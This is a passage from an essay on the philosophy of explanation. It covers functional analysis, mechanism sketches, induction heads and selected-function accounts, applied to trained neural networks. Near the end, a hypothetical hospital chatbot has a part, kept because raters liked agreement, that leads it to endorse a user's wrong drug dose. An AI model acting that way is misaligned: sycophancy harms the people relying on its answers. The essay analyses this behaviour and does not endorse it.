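However, the criteria measure how much an analysis would explain if it were true, not whether it is true. People can also multiply 24 by 13 by adding 24 thirteen times. This is a good analysis of a capacity to multiply, but it wrongly explains how someone got the answer if they used rows and carrying. Much of the later dispute about functional analysis concerns what it takes to tell such analyses apart.

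### The argument from multiple realisation

Cummins noticed that when the organisation of a system's parts explains most of a capacity, the physical details of those parts matter less. A person and a machine might therefore solve a problem in substantially the same way, whereas a bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds in quite different ways.

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had already used a similar idea to argue that psychology doesn't depend on neuroscience for its explanations. Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain can't be one state of the brain, because an octopus could feel pain with a very different nervous system. In 1974 Fodor gave the example of money. People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, which have nothing physically interesting in common, so a law of economics about payments has no counterpart in physics. If psychological states are like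 payments, a generalisation about memory might hold for every creature with a certain functional organisation, and a description of any one creature's neurons would leave it out.

Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, separates two claims that people make on this basis about psychology's autonomy. One is that psychologists may divide the mind into whatever states and processes suit their purposes, even if neuroscientists divide the brain differently. The other is that a psychological model can be an adequate explanation by itself. He defends both, but adds that evidence about the brain can still count for or against a psychological model, and that autonomy doesn't make the psychological explanation the only one.

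Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with an example about jade. "Jade" is a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are similarly tough. A geologist who tests a thousand pieces of jadeite can't assume that the results hold for nephrite. Kim concluded that if a psychological state has physically different realisations, we can't safely generalise from creatures with one realisation to creatures with another. So a psychological law would either apply only to creatures of one physical type or not be a law at all.

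Kim's point seems to hold for only some generalisations. If a wind-up alarm clock sounds at the time its owner sets, we can expect an electric one to do the same, because this follows from its being an alarm clock. But we can't conclude that the electric clock needs winding. Similarly, if two systems multiply with rows and carrying, a fault in carrying should produce similar errors in both, but we have less reason to expect them to fail in the same way when they overheat. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, also allows that functional generalisations can extend across different realisations, although she accepts other criticisms of functional analysis.

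### Functional analyses as mechanism sketches

In 2011 Piccinini and the philosopher Carl Craver made a different argument against the claim of autonomy. They argued that functional analyses are *mechanism sketches*, meaning mechanistic explanations that leave some of the parts unspecified. On their view, a functional analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation when researchers fill in the missing structural details. Piccinini had summarised the idea in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*.

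Suppose a psychologist says that people recognise a face by comparing it with a store of remembered faces. If this is correct, something in the brain must store the remembered faces and something must compare the new face with them. A neuroscientist who finds the brain areas responsible adds detail to the psychologist's explanation rather than offering a different kind of explanation.

Piccinini and Craver think that the psychologist's analysis isn't an explanation if she makes no claim about the brain. Two analyses can posit different steps and still predict the same behaviour. If neither includes a commitment about the parts that carry out its steps, nothing makes one correct and the other incorrect, and both are merely ways of predicting behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses brain imaging to illustrate why prediction alone isn't enough. Blood flow increases when people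 perform a cognitive task, but it doesn't explain how they perform it.

The argument is persuasive about what a true analysis requires. If a process has five steps, something has to carry them out. But it doesn't follow that the explanation has to name the parts that carry out the steps, or that the evidence for it has to come from examining those parts. A detective can have good evidence that a burglary needed both a lookout and a driver before she knows who they were.

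In a 2014 reply to Piccinini and Craver, David Barrett argued that researchers can often use behaviour to tell rival analyses apart, because different methods have different side effects. For example, someone who multiplies by repeated addition has to add 13 times for 24 × 13 and 93 times for 24 × 93, whereas someone who uses rows and carrying writes two rows for both. Timing them on the two problems would probably show which method each was using. Barrett considered the objection that a machine could use rows and then wait, to imitate the timing of repeated addition. He answered that experimenters might find a way to disrupt the waiting, and that an analysis with such an odd extra step would be less plausible anyway.

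Weiskopf objects to the idea that psychological models describe mechanisms. He points out that diagrams of mechanisms in neuroscience usually show where the parts are. An ion channel's shape and its position in the cell membrane both affect how it works. Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, by contrast, has boxes for a central executive and for separate stores of sounds and images. The arrows between them show how the components interact, but the length of the arrows has no meaning, and the model would be just as good if each component were spread across the brain.

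Piccinini and Craver answer that a part can be too spread out to describe tidily. Weiskopf thinks this makes the word "mechanism" too broad to be interesting. He mentions central banks, which we can explain by their effects on lending and money markets without asking where those markets are. If this counts as a mechanistic explanation, it is hard to think of an explanation of a complex physical system that wouldn't.

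Weiskopf also denies that psychological models are always incomplete. He admits that most current ones are sketchy, but there are two ways to add detail. A psychologist can say more about what information a memory store holds and how people retrieve it, or a neuroscientist can say which cells are involved. Only the second kind of detail requires neuroscience, and Weiskopf sees no reason why the first kind couldn't be enough. Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, disagrees about three of Weiskopf's examples, which are models of how people recognise and categorise objects. In model-based imaging, researchers calculate the quantities that a psychological model posits and look for brain activity that rises and falls with them. Povich uses such research to argue that the three models are mechanism sketches.

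*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* is broadly sympathetic to the sketch view but raises a different objection. Piccinini and Craver set out to describe what psychologists' explanations are, but their argument is about what those explanations should be. Even if explanations without neural detail are bad, psychologists may still intend to give them. The paper suggests checking whether psychologists replace functional terms with neural ones as evidence about the brain comes in. It reports that Catherine Stinson found several cases in research on attention and memory where they had not. This is a fair criticism of a claim about how psychology is practised, but it matters less for trained models, where the question is what a functional analysis can establish, whatever its author intended.

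### An analysis supported by response times

In a 1966 report, the psychologist Saul Sternberg described an experiment that both sides of this dispute can use. He showed people a short list of digits, waited, then showed them a test digit and asked them to pull one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. People rarely made mistakes, so he measured how long they took. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds, whether or not the test digit had been on it.

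Sternberg concluded that people search their memory of the whole list before answering, even if they have already passed the matching digit. If they had compared the test digit with one remembered digit at a time and stopped at a match, a six-digit list would have taken six comparisons when the test digit was absent, but only three and a half on average when it was present. At 38 milliseconds per comparison, that is 228 milliseconds against 133, so people should have said "yes" about 95 milliseconds sooner than "no", but they didn't.

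Few people would have guessed this from introspection, and the analysis doesn't refer to neurons. Lawrence Shapiro used the experiment in 2017 to argue that a functional analysis can explain without being a sketch of anything. As Rumana presents his argument, Sternberg asked why people took as long to say "yes" as "no", rather than less time. "They checked every digit before answering" seems to answer that question completely. Learning which brain cells did the checking would teach us more about memory, but it wouldn't improve that answer.

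Shapiro's argument works if Sternberg's analysis is true, but later work on the experiment gives some support to Piccinini and Craver. James Townsend and other psychologists showed that response times like these don't prove that people check one digit at a time. Suppose people compare the test digit with all six memorized digits at once, but have a fixed amount of mental capacity to share among the comparisons. Each comparison then runs at a sixth of full speed, so all six finish after 228 milliseconds, the same time a one-at-a-time search would take. If people wait for every comparison to finish before answering, "yes" and "no" will again take equally long.

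So the response times are good evidence against a one-at-a-time search that stops at a match, and weaker evidence for the search that Sternberg proposed. Further behavioural experiments may distinguish between the remaining possibilities, and psychologists have tried many. Still, the case shows a limit of Barrett's reply. We can use side effects only to choose between analyses that somebody has thought of, and a new analysis may have the same side effects as an old one.

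### Whether tasks are independent of mechanisms

Rumana thinks the sketch argument fails for two sorts of question. When we explain a general type of behaviour, we may want the explanation to cover many physically different individuals, so it makes sense to leave out their parts. When we ask why one thing happened rather than another, as Sternberg did, a single functional fact can be enough. She says the argument works only if we want to explain everything about one particular event. For example, a complete explanation of one person's pull on a lever would have to include everything that made a difference to it, including the parts of the person's brain.

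This is a large concession, because people seldom ask for a complete explanation. Someone studying a language model usually wants to know why models of a certain type do something, or why a particular model gave one answer rather than another. An engineer investigating a serious accident might want a fuller explanation, but even she would probably ignore most of the model's arithmetic.

Rumana's main proposal is that a functional analysis has a subject matter, the task, that mechanistic explanations leave out. Sternberg wanted to explain how people managed to give the correct answer, not only why their arms moved. Whether an answer was correct depended on facts about the experiment that are not part of the participant's brain: which digits the ink marks stood for, whether the test digit was on the list, and what meaning the instructions assigned to each lever.

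On this view, a functional analysis shows how steps in the person line up with the structure of the task. The marks stand for digits, and the person represents digits. The test digit either is or isn't on the list, and the person identifies which. Rumana describes this as an order-preserving mapping in which each step in the person must also "register" the matching element of the task. The mapping runs in only one direction, because the person may do things that the task doesn't require. For example, people kept checking after they found a match. The instructions didn't imply this, so Sternberg needed the response times to discover it.

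Rumana doesn't claim to have proved that tasks are independent of mechanisms. Many philosophers would say that a system's task is just whatever the system does, or whatever evolution selected it to do. If they are right, the task adds nothing, and the sketch argument still holds. If correctness instead depends on facts outside the system, functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation. She concludes that the whole dispute may depend on which view is right.

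Rumana's condition seems easier to meet for trained models than for animals. Engineers write the training objective before training ends, and a benchmark's answer key exists whether or not any model can match it, so what counts as a correct output doesn't depend on the mechanism that produces it. But explaining a model still requires some evidence about what happens inside it, because on her account a functional analysis describes how the task corresponds to steps in the system. A functional explanation can therefore differ in kind from a mechanistic one and still depend on facts about the mechanism.

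### Applying the dispute to neural networks

Philosophers of machine learning have mostly sided with the mechanists. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), Marcin Rabiza treats functional analyses of networks as mechanism sketches. He recommends studying a network the way biologists study an unfamiliar organ, by dividing what it does into simpler operations, finding the components that carry them out, and checking that these components together produce the behaviour. The components may be single neurons, layers, patterns of activation or *circuits*, which are groups of connected components that do a job together.

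Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook reach a similar conclusion in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They complain that researchers usually apply separate methods to separate questions about a model, and that the answers don't add up to an account of how the model works as a whole. They think safety requires such an account, which they call "functional understanding". They mean knowing how a system's parts are organised to do what it does, which is much closer to Cummins than to the "functional understanding" that Páez took from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. This helps explain why they think it requires looking inside the model. Their argument is strongest for the whole system, since nobody can test a large model on every kind of input. It is weaker for a single, well-defined capacity, where we may learn a lot from a few careful experiments on behaviour.

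Weiskopf's argument with Piccinini and Craver also has different consequences for networks. Weiskopf would reserve the word "mechanism" for accounts that include some information about the location or physical structure of the parts. But researchers identify the components of a network's circuits by their place in a calculation, not by their location on a chip. By Weiskopf's standard, then, even a detailed description of those circuits would be closer to a psychological model than to a mechanism. This suggests that the label isn't very important here. The important practical question is whether researchers can support an analysis from the model's outputs or have to examine its weights and activations.

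Another disagreement is about whether existing theories of explanation apply to networks at all. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021) that four familiar accounts of scientific explanation, including the mechanistic one, apply to networks as they would to anything else. On one of these accounts, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and initial conditions. We can likewise deduce a network's output from its input, its weights and the rules of arithmetic. They say the network can still be explained this way even if the deduction is far too long for anyone to follow, though the explanation would then be hard to understand.

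Páez doubts that the traditional accounts of explanation are useful for machine-learning models. Those accounts require an explanation to be true, and he thinks that for many of these models nobody can give a true explanation that the people affected would understand. He would therefore start from what helps people understand a model, and accept simplified explanations that are strictly false.

Both sides accept that the complete calculation exists and is too long for anyone to take in, but they disagree about whether to call it an explanation. Cummins's criteria don't settle this. The full list of a network's multiplications, which Davies and Khakzar called a trivial answer, should count as an excellent analysis under those criteria, because it divides a sophisticated capacity into very simple ones of a quite different kind, with an enormously complex organisation. The criteria seem to need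 a further condition, that someone can follow how the organisation produces the capacity. This condition partly supports Páez's view, but it doesn't support his willingness to accept false explanations, because a functional analysis can leave out most of the arithmetic and still be true.

### Induction heads

The best-known analysis of this kind in language models concerns a simple capacity. Suppose an invented name, Zorvath Quill, appears early in a story. When "Zorvath" appears again, a good language model will predict "Quill", even though the name was not in its training data. For simplicity, assume each half of the name is one token.

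Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explained how small models do this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a series of layers. Many of these layers contain *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a list of numbers *q*ᵢ, called a query. For each position *j* up to and including *i*, it computes another list *k*ⱼ, called a key. The head multiplies the two lists together number by number and adds up the results to get a score *s*ⱼ, usually after some rescaling. The weight it gives to position *j* is

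exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ)

where the sum runs over all the available positions. If one position scores 6 and twenty others score 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.95, so nearly all the information that the head passes on comes from there.

The analysis divides the capacity to continue "Zorvath" with "Quill" into three steps:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Quill" now carries the information that "Zorvath" preceded it.
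2. When "Zorvath" appears again, a head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record, so it gives most of its weight to the position of "Quill".
3. The later head copies "Quill" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "Quill" as the next token.

The later head is an *induction head*. The analysis does well by Cummins's criteria because neither head can continue a repeated name by itself, and the explanation depends on the order in which they work, since the later head needs the record the earlier one made.

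In a follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied how these heads affect what models do. They measured how much earlier text improves a model's predictions by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this improvement jumped during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed no such jump. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a key could include information about the preceding token, which made the early head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced the improvement from earlier text.

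Someone looking only at the model's outputs could have established the capacity itself by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking whether its predictions improved the second time. Using a random sequence rules out the possibility that the model had memorised the phrase. She could also have changed "Quill" to another token at its first appearance and seen the prediction change with it. She could have varied the distance between the two appearances of "Zorvath" to check that the model wasn't just copying whatever stood a fixed number of tokens back.

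| Claim | Could outputs alone support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can continue a pair of tokens that it never met in training | Yes, by repeating random sequences |
| The prediction depends on what followed the earlier appearance | Yes, by changing that token |
| The model relies on a match with the current token, not on a fixed distance | Yes, by varying the distance |
| The capacity needs at least two layers in a standard transformer | Partly, by comparing the outputs of models with different numbers of layers |
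| One head records the preceding token, and a later head uses the record | No, this took evidence from weights and activations |

These experiments would have supported a rough functional analysis in which the model finds an earlier appearance of the current token, retrieves the token that followed it, and predicts that token again. This does explain why the model predicts "Quill" rather than some other name, and it has much in common with Sternberg's explanation. But it wrongly suggests that the model first finds the earlier "Zorvath" and then moves one place to the right. In the circuit the researchers found, the record of what came before "Quill" is already in place when the model reaches the second "Zorvath", and the induction head attends directly to "Quill".

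A transformer could also do it the other way, with one head finding the earlier "Zorvath" and picking up its position in the text, and a later head looking one position further on. On most inputs the two methods would give the same predictions, much as networks that add numbers can get the same answers by different methods. Someone might be able to find an input on which only one method fails, such as a text in which information about position is unreliable, but only after thinking of both methods.

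She would also have to do without reaction times, Sternberg's main source of evidence. A standard transformer runs through the same layers for every token, and for a text of a given length it does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not "Zorvath" has appeared before. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about how it found the answer from the time it takes to produce a token. But its outputs are richer than a person's, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. Small changes in these probabilities may expose side effects that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Researchers can also run the model on millions of texts without fatigue affecting the results.

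Looking inside a larger model also showed that some of the heads that copy repeated tokens did a looser version of the same job on other text. When the model read a passage in English followed by its French translation, for example, these heads tended to attend to the English word whose translation should come next. Copying and translation would look unrelated from the model's outputs alone. On Cummins's definition, the same head has one function relative to an analysis of copying and may have another relative to an analysis of translation.

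The evidence is less complete for large models. Olsson and colleagues could freely remove heads and alter architectures in small models, but for the largest they relied mainly on seeing induction heads and the benefit from earlier text appear at the same time. An outside observer might also collect this kind of evidence, and it leaves open whether other components that formed in the same period produce much of the benefit.

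## Explaining a trait by what training selected it for

The analysis of induction heads explains how a model continues a repeated name, but not why the model has these heads. The obvious answer, which cites a selected function, is that training produced and kept them because continuing repeated names lowered the loss. Someone could explain the copying itself the same way without looking inside the model, but a trait can be useful even if training didn't select it for that use.

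### Wright's conditions and later versions

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X being there, and X is there because it does Z. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. We have hearts because they pump, and we would have them even if they were silent, so pumping is a function and thumping isn't. Wright meant his formula to cover deliberate design as well as evolution, since in both cases what something does affects whether it exists.

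The formula is too broad. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a well-known counterexample from Christopher Boorse. A gas hose has a leak, which persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and releasing gas is a consequence of the leak, but few people would say that this is the leak's function.

Later accounts exclude the leak by adding conditions on a thing's history. On Ruth Millikan's account, roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did. A new clock's buzzer has the function of waking people because makers copied it from buzzers that woke people. The leak in the hose doesn't qualify because it is not a copy of anything. Millikan also allows derived functions, which a new thing can get from the function of whatever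 produced it.

On Justin Garson's account, a trait can have a function without being copied, but it must have competed with others. He defines a trait's function as the activity that led to its being reproduced or retained more than its rivals in a population. Retention matters because some kinds of selection involve no offspring. In a developing brain, for example, some connections between cells survive and others wither, depending partly on how active they are. Without the population requirement, every durable thing would have a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but one rock's hardness doesn't affect how long its neighbour lasts, so on Garson's view they don't compete and resisting the waves is not their function. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, likewise suggests that Wright's causal condition can hold when a process selects an item from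 a variety of options because it has the relevant effect.

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini find one consequence of these accounts counterintuitive. If a new mutation lets a bacterium digest a type of sugar, the trait helps it survive at once, but on a selection account the trait has no function until selection has acted on it. This is less of a problem for someone who wants to explain why a trait is there, because the trait arose in the first mutant by chance, not because it was useful.

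### Elster's demand for a feedback process

The same issue came up in a dispute about Marx. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), G. A. Cohen defended functional explanations of whole societies, such as the claim that a society has certain property relations because they help its productive powers to grow. He supported these explanations with what he called consequence laws, which say, roughly, that if an arrangement would have a certain effect, the arrangement comes about. Cohen thought we could have good evidence for such a law before we knew how the effect brought the arrangement about. He argued that naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have certain features because the features are useful.

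Jon Elster replied in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982) that social scientists had relied on this permission far too often. He held that an institution's benefit to a group explains the institution only if the benefit maintains the institution through a feedback loop that passes through the group. He also required that the people involved didn't intend the benefit or recognise where it came from, since otherwise their intentions would be enough to explain the institution. In one of the few examples he thought came close, firms may follow rules of thumb without knowing that the rules raise profits, and the market then drives out firms with worse rules.

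Elster worried that consequence laws can hold for the wrong reason. Suppose rich towns build theatres because rich people enjoy plays, and a theatre brings in trade only if the town is already rich. Then the towns that build theatres are the ones where theatres would bring in trade, as a consequence law would predict, but the trade doesn't explain why the towns build them. Cohen accepted that there must be some process by which the effect matters, but he thought we can be justified in citing the effect before we know what that process is.

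Cohen seems right that evidence for a functional explanation can come before anyone knows the mechanism, and Elster seems right that a correlation between a trait's usefulness and its presence is weak evidence by itself. Elster's demand for a mechanism is unusually easy to meet in general terms for trained models, because engineers wrote the feedback process and can run it again, but it still has to be met for each trait. Suppose a chatbot declines to discuss its maker's lawsuits, and this protects the company's reputation. The reputation was never part of the calculation that changed the weights, so this benefit explains the trait only if it influenced training indirectly, for example because managers who cared about the company's reputation told the people rating answers to mark such discussions down.

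### Whether people's judgements follow Wright's condition

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, tested whether ordinary judgements depend on this kind of history. In some of the stories they gave to 36 Harvard undergraduates, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and large caves are popular because they echo. The stories differed in why all her caves ended up large:

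| Story | Did the echo help bring about the large caves? | Participants who accepted a functional explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sally enlarges the caves to make them echo | Yes, and she intended it | 86% |
| Sally doesn't know about the echoes, but sees that large caves are popular and enlarges the rest | Yes, without her knowing | 50% |
| Sally enlarges the caves by accident while reinforcing them | No | 17% |

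The percentages combine the cave stories with matching ones about artefacts and parts of animals. Whether a story was about a cave, an artefact or a part of an animal made no significant difference to whether participants accepted "because larger caves produce audible echoes" or its equivalent. The history in the story did make a significant difference, as Wright's condition would predict, but the condition doesn't explain why half of the participants rejected the functional explanation when Sally enlarged the caves without knowing about the echoes.

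They might have missed the part the echoes played. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo and Carey asked 32 students whether a feature would probably have been absent if it hadn't had its useful effect. The students agreed 81% of the time but accepted the functional explanation only 53% of the time. Most of them therefore understood the effect's causal role, but many still rejected the explanation.

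The missing intention didn't seem to be the problem either. In a third experiment, participants read about lemurs whose large eyes help them catch insects in dim light. When natural selection had produced the eyes, 94% accepted the functional explanation, compared with 78% when anthropologists had bred the lemurs for it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lombrozo and Carey suspected that people want the process to fit a predictable pattern, as natural selection does and Sally's business decision doesn't. They tested this with stories about Fred, a genetic engineer who gives his gophers whatever features sell well, without knowing why those features sell. Participants accepted the functional explanation 58% of the time after reading one such story, and 81% of the time if they had first read two similar stories about Fred. Repeating stories about accidents had no such effect.

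On one account, the purpose of explanations is to pick out information people can use in new cases. Both oxygen and a campfire are necessary for a forest fire, but we mention the campfire because it is more likely to make the difference next time. On this account, a feature's function is worth citing when we can expect the process that produced the feature to produce others because of what they do.

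A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings is in much the same position as Sally and Fred. It wants answers that users like, but it may not know which features make users like them. Wright's condition can still hold, and training applies the same rule at every step, so it has the regularity that participants seemed to want. But participants were told the history in the experiments, while we usually have to find out the history of a trained model.

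### Whether gradient descent is a selection process

In evolution, variants arise more or less at random, and the ones that leave more offspring persist. Gradient descent works on a single set of weights and calculates which way to move them instead of trying out alternatives. This difference might suggest that gradient descent designs or sculpts a model rather than selecting it.

Gradient descent differs less from selection among random variants than it seems to. Suppose we tried many tiny random changes to the weights, multiplied each by how much it lowered the loss (a negative number if the loss rose), and averaged the results. The average would point in almost the same direction as the step gradient descent takes. Gradient descent therefore calculates roughly the same change that selection among small variants would find by trial. In both cases, a change happens because of its effect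 on the loss, which is what Wright's condition requires.

Butlin reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He describes an abstract pattern shared by learning and natural selection, in which something with changeable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback determines which features persist. In evolution the features are the traits in a population, and in a neural network they are combinations of weights. He thinks the analogy is imperfect, since evolution acts on populations and learning acts on single systems, but good enough for training to give parts of a network functions. He also follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting learning from feedback as a source of functions because, like natural selection and unlike a leaking hose, it builds up complex systems that can bring about results reliably.

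Garson's requirement of a population is harder to satisfy. Weights don't reproduce, and gradient descent changes them rather than discarding the less successful ones. But parts of a network do interfere with one another in roughly the way he requires. Once one part has reduced the error on a kind of example, little error is left to strengthen any other part that could have done the same job.

Some training looks more like selection in the ordinary sense. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to produce similar outputs. A common method for language models samples several answers to one question, then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The answers are variants, and the reward selects among them. Developers also train several versions of a model and release the one they prefer.

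Some features of a trained network may have no selected function. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, and gradient descent alone leaves it at its starting value. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight usually stays large only if the loss gradient keeps pushing it back up. A large weight is then some evidence that the weight was useful, though only on the training examples. This holds even if training didn't find the best possible solution to the task.

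### Two inputs that always agree

A small case shows how much the training examples can leave open. Suppose a model has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The first input records whether a photograph contains a cow's shape and the second whether it contains grass, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The output should be 1 if there is a cow. In training, every photograph shows a cow on grass, so both inputs and the target are always 1.

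With squared loss, the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², and its slope with respect to each weight is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1). Both weights start at 0. If the step size is 0.1, training goes like this:

| Step | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| In the end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

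For a cow on a beach, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between "cow" and "no cow".

Nothing in the training settles whether this model was selected to track cows or to track grass. Any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero, including 1 and 0, which rely entirely on the cow, and 0 and 1, which rely entirely on the grass. Training also changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them, *w*₁ − *w*₂, stays constant. That difference is the model's output for a cow on a beach. For example, weights that start at 0.6 and 0 end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the output on the beach is 0.6. What the model does when the inputs disagree therefore depends only on its starting weights, while the selected effect, a low loss on cows in fields, is the same in every case.

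Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. They disagree about whether evolution selected the frog's detector for finding flies or for finding small dark moving things. In the frogs' history, such things were nearly always flies.

With a model, we can resolve this ambiguity by adding training data. If we add a photograph of a cow on a beach, with inputs 1 and −1 and a target of 1, the weights have to satisfy both *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 1. The only solution is *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, and we can then say that training selected the model to track the cow. So a claim about a selected function can be no more specific than the contrasts in the training data, unless it also cites something else about the training, such as the starting weights.

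### Functions from reinforcement and from supervised learning

Butlin thinks the kind of training also affects what sort of claims about function are justified. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct output. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The label AlexNet gave one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next. In reinforcement learning, an action usually affects which situation the system faces next, and the feedback doesn't include the correct action.

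This matters because an action can be worth taking for the sake of later ones. Butlin explains how a method called Q-learning discovers this. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that in some game a coin is worth 1 point, and a key is worth nothing but opens a door worth 10. Once the system has learned the value of opening the door, and if γ is 0.9 and its estimate for taking the key is still 0, the expression for taking the key equals 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the key goes up, and the system comes to prefer the key to the coin.

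We can then explain why the system takes the key by citing what taking it leads to. Butlin concludes that both kinds of training give functions to parts of a network, but that only reinforcement learning of this sort gives the whole system a goal. A "goal" in his sense doesn't require the system to have anything in mind. Whether a rewarded system aims at reward itself is a separate question.

Butlin's test case is an imitator. Suppose we record what a game-playing system does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train another network to do the same. The two behave identically, but Butlin holds that only the original has a goal, because the imitator's training was not sensitive to what its actions led to. This is a reasonable way to distinguish their histories, but it means that systems can differ in selected function and still behave the same. We can predict what the imitator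 will do just as well by treating it like the original, at least in the situations we recorded.

The imitator's actions may still have derived functions. It takes the key because its training data contained key-taking, and the data contained it because key-taking had helped the original system score well. On a generous reading of Millikan's account, the copied action could inherit the function of opening the door. A language model that writes "please" is a similar case. People write the word partly because it gets them what they want, but training on next-token prediction kept the behavior in the model only because the word was likely to come next.

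Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict the next word have goals, because their predictions during training don't affect the text that follows. His account's implications are less clear for a model that reinforcement learning has trained to give single answers. If we treat the whole answer as one output, nothing comes after it, and the case resembles choosing among slot machines, which Butlin says is not enough for agency. But if we describe the same training as producing one output per word, earlier words do affect later inputs, and the model can learn to choose them for that effect. The uncertainty disappears for models trained on long tasks, such as repairing a program and running its tests, because each action changes what the model sees next.

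### Where a component's function comes from

The functions discussed so far come from training. Other accounts assign functions differently, and they differ on when part of a network is malfunctioning. Tugby, in *Teleology*, holds that an adequate theory of function should distinguish malfunction from the mere absence of a function. A stopped clock is malfunctioning, but a stone that doesn't tell the time just lacks that function.

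We usually say that an artefact's parts have the functions their designers intended, but nobody designed the parts of a trained network. Hurshman argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that such parts lack functions that derive from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about what the parts do.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, answers that intentions can give a part a function indirectly. On this account, the whole system has a deployment function, which is what people use it to do. For a chatbot, that might be answering factual questions. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. The abstract compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about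 the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this view the minerals' function was to form plates.

The proposal resembles the goal-contribution account that Dong and Piccinini defend for living things. They say a heart's function is to pump because hearts regularly contribute to survival by pumping. For a network, the proposal replaces survival with the users' purposes. Neither account depends on the trait's history.

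Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. One part of the network recalls the standard dose of each drug. Another part makes the chatbot agree with whatever the user has said, and training kept it because the people rating answers liked agreement. The accounts judge the two parts differently:

| Source of a part's function | The first part recalls a wrong dose | The second part leads the chatbot to endorse a user's wrong dose |
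|---|---|---|
| Its role in some capacity of the system | Not clearly a malfunction, since the part may just be playing another role | No malfunction |
| Training history | Malfunction, if training kept the part for recalling doses | No malfunction, since the part does what training kept it for |
| Beliefs of the engineers about the part | No malfunction, since the part has no such function | No malfunction, for the same reason |
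| Deployment | Malfunction | The chatbot fails at its task, but the part has no deployment function to fail at |

The entry for deployment in the last column follows from the definition. Agreeing with users does not contribute to accurate answers, so on this account the agreeable part has no function and can't malfunction, however much harm it does. On the training-history account, the part is working perfectly. That result is stranger but still informative, because it means the fault lies in what the developers rewarded, and the hospital won't fix it by repairing a broken part.

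The abstract's main argument for deployment functions is that people who study the insides of models usually want to know how parts contribute to the tasks we use models for now, rather than to what training rewarded. This is a good reason to use deployment functions when judging whether a model works, but they can't explain, in Wright's sense, why a part is there. The hospital's purpose came after training and had no influence on the weights. It would have had some influence if the developer had retrained the model because of the hospital's complaints, or had chosen among several trained versions with hospitals in mind. The purpose would then have been part of the model's causal history, through the kind of feedback process Elster asked for.

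### Changing the training and watching the trait

If a trait exists because of its effect on the reward, training that no longer rewards that effect should produce less of the trait. Researchers can often run this test on models, whereas it is slow with animals and impossible with past societies.

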